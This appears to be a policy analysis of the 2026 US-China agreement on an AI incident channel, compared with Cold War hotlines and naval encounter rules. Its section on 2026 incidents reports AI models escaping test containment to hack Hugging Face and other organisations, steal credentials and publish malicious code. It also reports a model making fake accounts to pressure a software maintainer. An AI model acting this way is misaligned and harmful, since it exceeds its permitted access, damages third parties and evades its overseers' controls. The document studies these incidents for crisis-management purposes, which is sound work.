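| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Subject of the dialogue | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
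| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | They "agreed to establish" one for "SI incidents" | They "agree to establish" one for "AI incidents" |

Trump dislikes the term "AI" and uses "super intelligence" instead. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the new name, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But the Chinese government used "AI" throughout its English text, as did the state news agency Xinhua in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Either Beijing had not agreed to the name, or it did not think the agreement applied to its own documents.

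The difference in names is harmless as long as both governments mean the same systems, as they now seem to. But AI researchers normally use "superintelligence" much more narrowly, for an AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field. An official who wanted to avoid reporting an embarrassing failure could read "SI incidents" in that sense and argue that an ordinary model's failure did not count. The governments can prevent this by writing a definition, which would be useful whichever name they choose.

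Both governments wrote of the "next" exchange, so both presumably count the New York talks as the first. The White House treated the dialogue as already existing, but both governments wrote about the channel as something they still had to create.

The two governments agreed to establish a means of communication, but they did not promise to use it or to notify each other when something goes wrong. The United States and the Soviet Union likewise created the hotline first, and only in 1971 agreed on some of the events that called for a message.

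### Who answers, and what must they report?

In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what kinds of notification each side would give. Wu called China's one-page statement on the whole visit "light on details".

The published texts do not name an office at either end of the channel. The US Treasury negotiated it, but the National Security Council and the State Department ran the 2024 talks. According to Geopolitechs, the Chinese delegation in 2024 had support from the science ministry, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the industry ministry. Any of these bodies might be a candidate to receive alerts. The choice affects what the channel can do, because a diplomat can pass on a warning about a dangerous model but probably can't judge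 whether the warning is true.

The scope is also uncertain because neither government defined an incident. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), a summary of a November speech by Bessent, describes a channel through which either country could alert the other to serious incidents "involving its models". If that is the intended scope, each government would report only on systems from its own country. That would exclude Ruhl's example of a dangerous model from a laboratory in a third country, which both governments might urgently want to discuss. But the phrase comes from a news summary and may not reflect the terms of any agreement.

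A military accident might be handled through this channel or under the planned military memorandum on crisis communication. If a drone running on AI struck a ship, both arrangements could apply, and each side might send its message through a different one.

On speed, Newsroom America used the word "promptly", but neither government has said how many hours that means. A deadline would be hard to apply without a rule about when it starts, because a company may notice strange behaviour in a model days before it understands the cause, and its government may hear about it even later.

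The least discussed question is what happens after an alert. The recipient might have to confirm that the message arrived, answer questions or keep the contents secret. The American and Chinese texts mention none of these duties. The 1963 memorandum did not require a reply either, but the omission is more serious here because Beijing has a record of leaving calls unanswered.

Some of this vagueness has good precedents, since neither the 1963 memorandum nor the Incidents at Sea Agreement defined the events it was meant for. But both settled how to pass messages, so an admiral knew whom to contact to argue about whether something was an incident.

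The short announcement of September 2026 is closer to Moscow's acceptance of the hotline in principle, on 5 April 1963, than to the detailed memorandum that followed 76 days later, on 20 June. At the same pace, Washington and Beijing would have a detailed text around 11 December 2026, so a wait of ten or eleven weeks would not show that the promise had failed. The hotline was probably easier to work out, because officials already knew what a teleprinter message was, while officials now have to decide what counts as an AI incident.

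### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen summit

On 10 November, a week before travelling to China, Bessent spoke to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. In prepared remarks released by the Treasury, he said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue on superintelligence. He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report. He also expected the two countries to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command".

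More than six weeks after the announcement, Bessent, who had negotiated the direct channel for serious incidents, still described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish. He did not claim that it was working. Newsroom America also lists the channel among the things the two sides expected to do.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Trump said that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence and shared a strong interest in it, without giving a specific definition, according to the same article. Xi said they should "manage differences", but disputes over AI chips and export controls remained, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

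If BigGo Finance's report of "minimum guardrails" is right, Trump had changed his position since September, when he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. But BigGo Finance is a news aggregator, and the phrase does not identify any rule that a company or government would have to follow. Until one of the governments publishes what the guardrails are, it would be a mistake to count them as a third commitment alongside the dialogue and the channel.

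It also remains unclear after the summit whether the exchange promised for November took place. The September texts set up a dialogue between governments. The presidents talked about AI, but they did not define their subject, and their conversation is a poor substitute for a meeting of specialists with an agenda. Officials may have held such a meeting around the summit, where Bessent had said the dialogue would advance, but neither his speech nor Trump's remarks are evidence that they did, or that the incident channel has begun to operate.

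### Aims and doubts

The American government has given two reasons for talking, and they can conflict. Bessent wants to keep dangerous models away from criminals and avoid misunderstandings with China. He also wants to stay ahead of China, and told his New York audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries. An alert about a serious failure could help prevent misuse and misunderstandings but make it harder to stay ahead, because a competitor might learn from it which models had failed and how.

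Chinese officials put less emphasis on accidents. Guo said in May that the two leading AI powers should promote the technology's development and improve its governance, so that it contributes to "the progress of human civilization". In this view, AI talks are about shaping the rules for a technology that China wants to develop, and an incident channel is a small part of those talks.

That helps explain the main Chinese doubt, which is about who sets the agenda. Asia Times quotes a commentator named Chen, who argues that Washington is using the talks to push through global AI rules that would keep other countries at a permanent disadvantage. He says China wants a fairer voice in governing the technology. He also complains that Washington wants "maximum political gain at minimum cost" and will not compromise in return on what China cares about most, such as access to technology.

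Chen called Trump's approach a tactic for the midterm elections in early November and predicted that Washington's policy of containing China would become more obvious afterward. The talks were not only an election tactic, since Bessent was still promoting the dialogue a week after the vote and Trump discussed AI with Xi the week after that. But according to BigGo Finance, the United States tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips just before the Shenzhen meeting, which fits Chen's prediction about containment.

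His objection is stronger against a broad dialogue about testing and governance, which could spread American standards, than against an incident channel. A channel that only carries warnings would not oblige China to adopt anyone's rules, and Beijing would receive alerts as well as send them. The objection would be stronger if Washington proposed the list of reportable incidents and the list matched the habits of American companies. Xiao is more hopeful than Chen and argues that the two countries should cooperate on practical matters while they compete, without waiting for the distrust to end.

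The Asia Society, an American policy institute, has argued that divided bureaucracies can leave a channel promised by leaders without a process for using it. Events since 2024 give this argument some support. In the United States, responsibility passed from the National Security Council and the State Department to the Treasury, whose officials do not test AI models or respond to cyberattacks. China sent foreign policy officials to Geneva and a vice-premier best known for trade negotiations to New York. The officials who would run the channel are therefore probably not the ones who agreed to it, and they may have had little say in its design.

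Senior politicians did have the advantage of being able to get a decision quickly. The two sides went from an American proposal to an announced agreement in under a week. Newsroom America reports Bessent as saying that the relationship between Trump and Xi now defined relations between their countries, and the two presidents were due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Chinese officials hesitate to talk to foreigners without permission from the top, so the channel may work only if Xi issues an order naming an office and allowing it to reply. Trump could give a similar order to an American agency, and neither president would have to settle the chip dispute first.

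## Would a hotline help in an actual AI incident?

Once Washington and Beijing have each named an office to run the 2026 incident channel, officials there could use it to warn the other side of a spreading danger, say that a harmful event was not an attack, ask for help in stopping it, or answer a question. Each use requires different facts, and in an AI incident the officials may have few of them.

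### Four messages and the facts they need

A warning is useful only if the recipient can act on it. The sender must know what is spreading, which systems it affects and how an engineer would recognise it, for example by the name of a malicious file. The sender does not need to know who started the incident or why. A message that "an American AI model may be attacking computer networks" would alarm Beijing without giving engineers there anything to block.

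Technical details matter less when the message is a disclaimer, such as "this was not an attack". The sender has to know that the event came from its own side and that nobody in its government ordered it. President Johnson could explain the aircraft near USS Liberty because his own navy had launched them. If a private company's model breaks into a Chinese network, the US government has to learn the facts from the company. It also has to check that none of its agencies was running a secret operation against the same network, and the official on duty may not have clearance to know about such an operation.

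To ask for help, a government has to admit that it has lost control of something. It also has to know what the other side can do, such as shutting down servers on the other side's territory. Some help is available without asking. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face fought the intrusion with a Chinese AI model running on its own machines, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026). Xiao names the developer as Z.ai. The model was free to download, so no government had to ask for it.

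Questions are easier to send, because the asking side only has to describe what it has seen. Beijing could send the addresses of the servers attacking a network and ask whether Washington knows whose they are. Beijing would learn something even from the reply "we don't know yet, but we are looking." But a side can only ask about an intrusion it has noticed.

The disclaimer matters most for preventing a war. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, describes AI agents hacking into an adversary's critical infrastructure, or into military networks entangled with those that control its nuclear weapons. She notes that the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review suggests Washington might use nuclear weapons in response to some non-nuclear attacks with strategic effects, possibly including cyberattacks. A government with such a policy needs to know quickly whether an intrusion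 was deliberate.

### What the nuclear and cyber links have carried

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which Washington and Moscow created in 1987, already do much of what an AI channel would need to do. The idea came partly from Senator John Warner, who had signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement as Navy Secretary, and Senator Sam Nunn. They wanted the centers to help manage crises and host talks on nuclear doctrine, as well as pass on treaty notices. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, report that Soviet negotiators insisted on a narrower role.

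Staff at each end contact each other every two hours to test the line. They translate incoming messages immediately and pass them to the relevant agencies. The two governments agreed on message formats in advance, so staff can send routine notices without a senior official's approval. Agreed formats would help with China, where officials may have to wait for permission from top leaders to reply.

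The events of 11 September 2001 show what such an office can add. The United States raised its military alert level that day while the Pentagon's link to the Russian military was down. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, used the American centre to tell Moscow that the alert was "not directed at Russia". Conditions were good for such a disclaimer, because Washington knew what it had ordered and Moscow could see the reason on television.

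In 1995 Norwegian scientists notified the Russian foreign ministry that they were about to launch a research rocket. The notice never reached the crews of Russia's early-warning system, and President Yeltsin and his commanders spent several minutes considering whether to activate the "nuclear briefcases" used to authorise a strike. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think the Russian centre, which is in the defence ministry, would have passed the notice to the right people. An AI warning could fail in the same way if it reached China's foreign ministry but not the engineers defending a network.

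In June 2013 Presidents Obama and Putin extended the system to cyber incidents. According to the White House (2013), they connected their countries' computer emergency response teams, which handle the technical response to hacking, and allowed urgent cyber messages to go through the nuclear centres. They also ordered a direct line between senior officials in the White House and the Kremlin.

The first known use of the cyber link came on 31 October 2016, eight days before the American presidential election. NBC Philadelphia quotes an official who said the message warned Moscow that international law, "including the law for armed conflict", applies in cyberspace. The Senate Intelligence Committee later counted eight messages, four from each side, of which only three had any substance. Washington sent technical details of the hacking, and Moscow denied any connection and said it had been a victim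 of some of the same activity.

We can learn little from this exchange about how well the link would work in an accident, because Washington already believed that Moscow was responsible. Electrospaces' *Obama used a cybersecurity link for the first time to warn Russia* (2016) argues that the two governments had built the channel for a different purpose, to exchange technical information about intrusions that one side might mistake for a deliberate attack.

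The small number of cyber messages is more discouraging. Gottemoeller and Zhukov print the American centre's message counts for 2017 to 2022, which total about 12,900 under New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, and 26 about cybersecurity. Even those 26 include notices exchanged with other members of a European security organisation, not just Russia. The treaty required the nuclear messages, whereas somebody had to decide that a cyber incident was worth reporting to a rival.

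In the main cyber agreement between Washington and Beijing, made during Xi's state visit in 2015, each government pledged not to conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for the benefit of its own companies. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, calls the pledge short-lived and unenforceable, and says that neither side trusts the other to judge "intent". An incident channel would require less of them, since neither government would have to give up an activity it values. But a government that used the channel to disclaim an incident would also be making a claim about its intent, so the same distrust could weaken the disclaimer.

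### Three designs and the problem of the threshold

Researchers have proposed several ways to set up an AI link. Ruhl's 2024 article starts from the leaders' hotline and the 1971 Accidents Agreement. Two later proposals come from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Karson and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, published as "Provisional Recommendations" after the May 2026 summit, proposes a link closer to the nuclear centres. Godek and Elmgren would create a standing dialogue that resembles the maritime talks of 1998.

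| | Ruhl | Karson and Koh | Godek and Elmgren |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Civilian or military AI incidents, and perhaps major training runs | A sudden event that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response | For the two sides to define together |
| Staffing | A new link or the existing hotlines, for use at the highest levels | Civilian agencies, with technical experts on each side | A coordinating group, with subgroups that include technical officials and industry |
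| Message format | Left open | A shared template for technical facts | For the dialogue to develop |
| Response time | Left open, though one scenario allows only minutes | Faster than the existing defence link | For the dialogue to develop |
| Practice | A shared habit of using hotlines | Regular exchanges outside emergencies | Routine information sharing, and reviews after incidents |

Karson and Koh are the most specific about who would answer the hotline. They suggest the State Department for the American side, because it already runs a nuclear centre, with support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main contact with AI developers. For the Chinese side, they suggest the foreign ministry with the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI. They prefer civilian agencies because political quarrels tend to interrupt military contacts first. They also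 say the existing Defense Telephone Link needs 48 hours' notice for a call, which would make it useless in a fast-moving incident.

*Incident reporting*, an undated proposal for the two countries, would have each side send a summary within 48 hours, covering the nature of the failure, its effects, and whether anyone has contained it. Two days might be soon enough to warn of a software flaw, but it would be far too slow for a disclaimer if the other government were deciding that night whether to retaliate.

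The reporting threshold is harder to settle than the deadline. Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2026 that the United States and China have no shared criteria for when an incident calls for a notice, and no common understanding of how to respond to one. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that he thinks this leaves room for one side to misread a technical event as an attack. Shared criteria would also make silence easier to interpret. If both governments have agreed that an event requires a message and none arrives, the affected country has some reason to worry.

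Karson and Koh's definition covers malfunction, compromise, misuse and unexpected behaviour, but not slow problems such as a gradual decline in a model's performance. Their emphasis on effects is sensible, because officials usually see the damage before they know the cause. But the definition still requires someone to know that an AI system was involved. An engineer watching an intruder move through a network may be unable to tell whether the intruder is a person or a model, so a workable rule would let governments report a serious intrusion before they know which it is.

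A high threshold also means that staff who handle one message every few years will forget the procedure, and that any message will look like a declaration of crisis. Karson and Koh therefore want three tiers of use, drawing on distinctions made by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Forum (2026) separates informal, continuous information sharing from incident reporting, in which a specific event triggers a formal notice to an authority. Routine exchanges about small failures would keep the channel working without anyone declaring an emergency.

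### Who knew what in 2026, and when

Several incidents in 2026 show how a hotline might have performed. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into outside systems during tests. The Indian Express (September 2026) reported that Google's Gemini did the same in "Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI".

#### OpenAI and Hugging Face

While OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in July 2026, the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, according to OpenAI's technical report. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's live servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. The numbers are from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before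 Hugging Face breach* (2026).

OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible for the intrusion Hugging Face had reported the week before, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*. In between, Hugging Face knew that someone had broken in, but OpenAI had the information that could explain the break-in. Unless OpenAI informed the US government before its announcement, Washington could have told Beijing little more than that a popular site had been hacked.

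From 21 July Washington could have sent Beijing a disclaimer, but OpenAI had just published one. A private message would have been more useful if it listed the other services the models had entered and the stolen credentials that might still work. But OpenAI did not know all of this at first. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) reported on 31 July that the models had reached more outside organisations than OpenAI initially said. A government that had repeated the first account would have had to correct it, and a suspicious recipient might have read the correction as an admission of guilt.

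#### Anthropic's three incidents, and a fourth

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company began the review on 23 July and had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs by the next day. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic contacted the three victims on 27 July and disclosed the incidents publicly on 30 July. The two organisations it reached had not noticed the intrusions.

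In each case Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access and asked it to break into a fictional target, but a misconfiguration had left the internet connection open. One model published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public repository where programmers download code. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems before PyPI's security systems removed it.

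No government could have sent a useful message about these incidents before 24 July, because neither Anthropic nor the victims it reached knew about them. By then the malicious package was long gone, so a warning about it would have been too late. If one of the 15 systems had belonged to a Chinese bank, Washington could have offered a disclaimer and technical help between 24 July and the public announcement six days later. A later report by Anthropic describes a fourth incident, from January, that the search missed and the company found only in August.

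A Chinese investigator would have had trouble telling these intrusions from deliberate attacks. One of Anthropic's models scanned about 9,000 targets before it found a company it could break into. The best proof that nobody intended to hit a real company is in Anthropic's records, but Anthropic initially planned to publish only one transcript, partly redacted, to protect the victims. A convincing denial of intent might therefore need more evidence than a company can easily release.

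#### When a government runs the test

In another case, a government agency was running the test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that on 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 during testing for which the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. The institute's "Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident" (October 2026) says the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer.

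In that case British officials had the records and could have contacted a foreign government without waiting for a company. But a government's disclaimer is harder to believe when that government launched the model. If an American agency had run the same test and the project's maintainer had worked for a Chinese ministry, Beijing would have had good reason to doubt that it was an accident.

OpenAI also said that in June 2026 one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australia is an American ally, and China might have drawn a very different conclusion from the same intrusion.

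Few of these events would clearly have met Karson and Koh's threshold, since none is known to have endangered lives and only the Hugging Face breach obviously called for a large response. An emergency-only channel might have gone unused all year, but participants in the routine exchanges Karson and Koh recommend would have had plenty to discuss.

### A port in China, hour by hour

Suppose an American company is testing a model's hacking skills on a server that someone has left connected to the internet. The model mistakes the scheduling system of a Chinese container port for its target and locks the operators out. It is 9 a.m. Friday in Beijing and 9 p.m. Thursday in Washington. Relations are tense, and Chinese commanders are watching American ships near Taiwan.

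In the first two hours, the cranes stop, and engineers suspect a fault before finding an intruder and tracing its traffic to rented servers in Virginia. The location does little to identify the intruder, because almost anyone can rent a server there. The port reports the intrusion to the Cyberspace Administration, and a military officer asks whether the Americans are preparing for something bigger. Nobody at the American company has noticed anything.

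At hour 3, a Chinese duty officer sends the server addresses and times of the intrusion through the channel and asks whether Washington recognises them. The American officer confirms receipt within minutes. Both officers can do this only because their governments authorised them in advance.

**Hours 4 to 7.** It is the middle of the night in Washington. The American officer asks the servers' owner who is renting them, and asks CAISI to call the main AI developers. Another official asks the military and the intelligence agencies whether the operation is theirs. At hour 7 the company finds the test and stops it, and the port's engineers see the hostile traffic end.

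**At hour 8,** Washington tells Beijing that a private company's test caused the disruption and that the company has stopped it. Washington also sends the technical details the port needs to repair its systems, and says the company is still looking for other victims. If the agencies have replied, Washington adds that no part of the US government ordered the intrusion.

**At hour 20,** the company finds that the model also entered a Chinese warehouse firm's systems. Washington sends a second message. The new information does not make the first message look false, because that message said the search was continuing.

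The channel helps most at hour 3, when a question from Chinese officials gives the United States a reason to start investigating. Those officials may never ask if they hide the port's failure out of embarrassment or have already decided that the United States is attacking. The firm that owns the servers may also refuse to name its customer without a court order.

The military and intelligence agencies could be slower still, because they may not want to reveal, even to other American officials, which Chinese networks they have entered. Washington might then be able to say truthfully that a company caused this disruption, but not to promise that no American agency is operating in Chinese ports.

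Eight hours is also optimistic, since OpenAI's announcement came the week after Hugging Face reported its breach. If the search took five days, the American office could only confirm each day that it was still looking. Whether that would restrain Beijing would probably depend on what else was happening around Taiwan.

### What could go wrong

Many doubts about an AI hotline arise because companies, not governments, usually have the information. CNAS (2025), an American research organisation, finds that expertise in advanced AI is concentrated in a handful of companies while the government is "playing catch-up". Al-Sayed says the nuclear centres differ because each government reports its own actions. She considers such a centre pointless for AI unless governments also regulate the companies, and worries that a channel between states would distract from a developer's responsibility for its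 own failures. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries.

One solution is to make companies report incidents to their own governments. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that American developers define in advance which events count as incidents and respond rapidly when one occurs. The proposal is modeled on the rules for aviation, nuclear power and risky biological research. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). Karson and Koh agree that domestic reporting is weak but would start on the channel anyway, since mature reporting systems might take too long to develop.

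Al-Sayed is right about warnings, because a government cannot pass on what no company has told it. Her objection is weaker when a government uses the hotline to ask questions. Anthropic found three incidents within a day of starting to look, after months in which it had no particular reason to search. A question from Beijing that included server addresses and times could give a company a reason to search.

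Slow *attribution* (working out who or what caused an event and whether they intended it) could also delay a message. The CIA director warned his Russian counterpart about election interference on 4 August 2016, but the US government did not publicly blame Moscow until 7 October. A White House official told the Senate committee that intelligence agencies often delay such statements because their cultures conflict, particularly over how confident to sound.

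That investigation dealt with an adversary that denied involvement, whereas a company whose model has caused an accident can search its own records. Karson and Koh exclude attribution from their channel. This would stop it from filling up with accusations, but it would also bar a government from saying "our company did this by accident." A better rule would let each government explain what came from its own side and leave accusations to other channels.

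A warning can also reveal a weakness. If Washington told Beijing that an American model had found a flaw in widely used software, Chinese hackers could exploit it before everyone had fixed it. Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher quoted in EconoTimes, suggests starting with technical information that gives away no sensitive details. Kimmel asked seven former American officials who had experience of talks with China to rate twelve topics for an AI dialogue. Only two scored above 50 per cent for feasibility: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The sample is tiny, but fixing software flaws is a promising topic because both countries run much of the same code.

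A stolen model would be harder to report. Telling Beijing that criminals had copied an advanced American model could help Chinese police stop them, but it would also tell Chinese intelligence that a copy was in circulation. Washington might reasonably stay silent even if the two governments had agreed on a reporting template.

A government could also lie over the hotline to buy time. For example, if it had broken into a network, it could deny responsibility to gain a few more hours inside. The Washington Times (2020) reported fears among American officials and analysts that crisis links with China could become tools of deception or attack. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, notes that the planned channel has no means of verification.

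Some rough numbers show how much this matters. Suppose Beijing thinks an intrusion is equally likely to be an accident or an attack. Washington would send a disclaimer after 90 per cent of accidents, and would falsely send one during 60 per cent of attacks. The disclaimer then raises the chance that it was an accident from 50 per cent to only 60 per cent:

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6

Now suppose that the hostile traffic also stops within an hour of the message. If this would happen after 90 per cent of accidents but in only 10 per cent of attacks, because most attackers want to keep their access, the chance of an accident rises from 60 per cent to about 93 per cent:

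(0.6 × 0.9) ÷ (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) ≈ 0.93

Stopping is a *costly signal*, an action that shows good intent because a state with bad intent would lose too much by taking it. The port's engineers can check it without trusting Washington. They should still defend their network, because an attacker may pause and come back.

Software moves too fast for a hotline to prevent the damage, but a hotline is mainly meant to influence a human decision about how to respond, which usually takes longer. The malicious package that Anthropic's model published was online for about an hour before automatic security systems removed it, sooner than any official could have sent a warning. In 2016, by contrast, American officials spent months preparing responses to Russian hacking and put off the main ones until after the election. A disclaimer that arrives eight hours after an intrusion may be too late to keep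 the port working that day but early enough to prevent retaliation. That advantage would disappear if either government allowed its software to strike back without a human decision.

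## Could encounter rules prevent accidents with military AI?

Unlike a hotline message, encounter rules can be programmed into an uncrewed boat months before it encounters another vessel. But the 1972 rules were orders to captains, and an autonomous system has no captain aboard and sometimes no radio link to one ashore.

### An agreement on autonomous incidents

In CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre propose the most direct adaptation of the 1972 agreement, an "international autonomous incidents agreement." It would set rules for how autonomous aircraft and vessels behave when they meet another country's forces, mainly in peacetime and in crises short of war. States would also notify each other of planned deployments in disputed areas, and their militaries would consult about incidents, possibly over a hotline. The agreement would not have to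 be legally binding, but it would probably need to be in writing.

The proposal addresses a difference in how sailors and software follow orders. A human officer can follow guidance such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war". An autonomous boat does what its programmers specified, even if no commander would still want that, and nobody can call it back if its radio link is down. Horowitz and Scharre compare this to the Battle of New Orleans, which British and American troops fought after their governments had signed a peace treaty. Part of the argument is out of date, because no AI system could make sense of such loose guidance in 2021, whereas current language models can explain it well. It is less clear that they would act on it consistently.

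The comparison with 1972 works because a rival navy can see whether an autonomous boat keeps its distance, even though it cannot read the boat's code. That inability to inspect code is a serious obstacle to arms control. The 1972 rules also covered visible behavior, so American admirals could check compliance without knowing what Soviet captains were thinking. Horowitz and Scharre also point to prize law, which for centuries governed which ships a warship or privateer could attack and how it had to treat their crews. Captains bound by prize law, like autonomous boats, operated for long periods without new orders.

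Ideally, breaking the rules would hurt the state that broke them. An army that kills surrendering soldiers soon faces enemies who fight to the death, so it has a selfish reason to take prisoners. One country could start alone by declaring that its autonomous ships will fire only if fired on first. If every navy adopted this "shoot-second" posture, neither ship in an encounter would be programmed to fire first. The posture still depends on accurate sensors, because a ship that misidentified a signal flare as gunfire would shoot at someone who had not fired.

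#### Marks and no-go areas

A navy could mark its autonomous systems with paint, lights, flags or radio broadcasts. A captain who knows that nobody is steering a boat is less likely to see an odd turn as hostile. But the degree of autonomy is hard to mark, because the same boat may follow a remote pilot's commands and then navigate by itself an hour later. CNAS notes that operators have sometimes misunderstood their own automated systems, and a foreign crew knows much less about them. A navy could also mark a remotely piloted boat as autonomous so that it could blame the software for a deliberate provocation. A light that meant only "nobody is aboard" would give other crews less information, but they could check it more easily.

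States might also keep autonomous systems out of some areas, such as demilitarised zones, airliner routes, waters that two countries claim, or other countries' exclusive economic zones. An accident would tend to be most dangerous where governments disagree about their rights, but staying out of such an area can look like giving up a claim. Washington would find it especially hard to stay out of other countries' economic zones, because a ban on uncrewed patrols in China's zone would concede much of Beijing's case against foreign surveillance there. CNAS expects exclusion to work best where both sides accept that a dispute exists and already have military arrangements for managing it.

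### The 1972 duties with nobody aboard

The 1972 agreement excludes drone aircraft. It would also leave out many uncrewed boats, because its definition of a warship requires a crew under naval discipline. The two governments could change those definitions in a few lines, but the agreement's duties need more thought.

**Obeying the rules of the road** is the easiest duty to transfer to software. Much of it is geometry, such as working out which ship has the other on its right, and software can calculate that without getting tired. It would also remove the risk of young captains showing off, which worried Soviet admirals around 1970. But a rival captain could exploit a boat that always gives way by repeatedly approaching from the side that obliges it to turn, herding it out of the area it was watching. Its owners would then be tempted to add exceptions, which would make the boat harder to predict.

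An uncrewed boat can easily switch on the lights for a vessel that cannot manoeuvre, or broadcast the course it intends to hold for the next two minutes, which is more than a flag can convey. It is harder for the boat to understand signals from others, particularly a voice on the radio in accented English. Some boats are also useful because they are hard to notice, and signalling could reveal them. The United States kept submerged submarines out of the 1972 rules for a similar reason, and navies would probably want an exemption for their stealthiest drones.

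The ban on simulated attacks needs the most rewriting. In 1972 a crew could show restraint by keeping its guns in their normal position. A small uncrewed boat may have no guns and may itself be the weapon, like the explosive boats Ukraine has used in the Black Sea. Heading toward a ship can then look like an attack, so the rule would have to specify a distance and perhaps a speed. The US Navy objected to fixed distances in 1972, but that objection is weaker for a machine because its programmers have to give it some number anyway.

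The practice of giving notice of hazards would change little, since people ashore would still send warnings three to five days ahead. CNAS would extend the practice to deployments in disputed areas. A navy won't announce each drone it sends to watch a rival quietly, but it might announce a test of twenty boats manoeuvring together, because a rival that came across them without warning could mistake them for an attack.

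Incidents could become easier to explain afterwards. A Soviet admiral could tell the Americans that he would punish a pilot, but they had to trust that other pilots would be deterred. A navy that finds a fault in its software can correct it on every boat of that type. The boat's log may also show what its sensors detected and which action the software selected, which is better evidence than a captain's memory. However, the navy might share only part of the log, because a rival could learn from it how good the sensors are. The navy might also be unable to recover the log if the boat sank or the rival captured it.

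### An uncrewed boat closes on a frigate

Suppose an American uncrewed patrol boat is identifying merchant ships in the South China Sea. Its satellite link has failed, and its software mistakes a Chinese frigate three nautical miles away for a cargo ship. The boat turns towards the frigate at 20 knots to read its name. The frigate is approaching at 15 knots, so they will meet in about five minutes.

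Without agreed rules, the frigate's captain calls the boat on the radio and gets no answer. The boat stays on the same bearing as it comes closer, so they will collide unless one of them turns. It could be a harmless camera platform or a floating bomb. He can turn away, but the boat may follow. If he sinks it, Washington will see an unprovoked attack on a boat that was only reading names.

A rule that uncrewed boats must stay one mile from warships would not prevent this encounter, which happens because the boat's software has not recognised a warship. The boat would have to keep that distance from every ship, at least when it has lost contact with its operators.

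The two navies could also agree on a radio code that makes an uncrewed boat turn away, however its software has classified the ship ahead. The captain would send the code when the boat is two miles away. If the boat turns, he has some evidence that it isn't attacking, since turning would end an attack. If it has not turned by one mile, he has a little over a hundred seconds before it reaches his ship, and he sinks it. Under the agreement, a navy could destroy a boat that ignored the code, and the boat's owner would treat this as the loss of a faulty machine.

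Chinese captains could use the code to drive off every American boat that watched them, so it should make a boat retreat only to the agreed distance, where the boat could keep watching. The code would not work if the frigate was jamming radio signals, and jamming may be why the boat lost its link. With ten boats approaching together, the captain might not have time to test each one.

### Who caused the real encounters?

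In December 2016, a Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone off the Philippines. The drone, a slow glider that collected ocean data, had done nothing unexpected. People on the Chinese ship decided to take it, and China returned it five days later.

On 14 March 2023, two Russian fighters intercepted an American MQ-9 surveillance drone over the Black Sea, dumped fuel on it and flew across its path. According to the US military, one of them struck its propeller, and the American operators had to bring it down in the water. Moscow denied any contact. The operators were flying the drone remotely, so autonomy had little to do with the collision. The Russian pilots chose to fly dangerously close, although they probably didn't mean to hit the drone.

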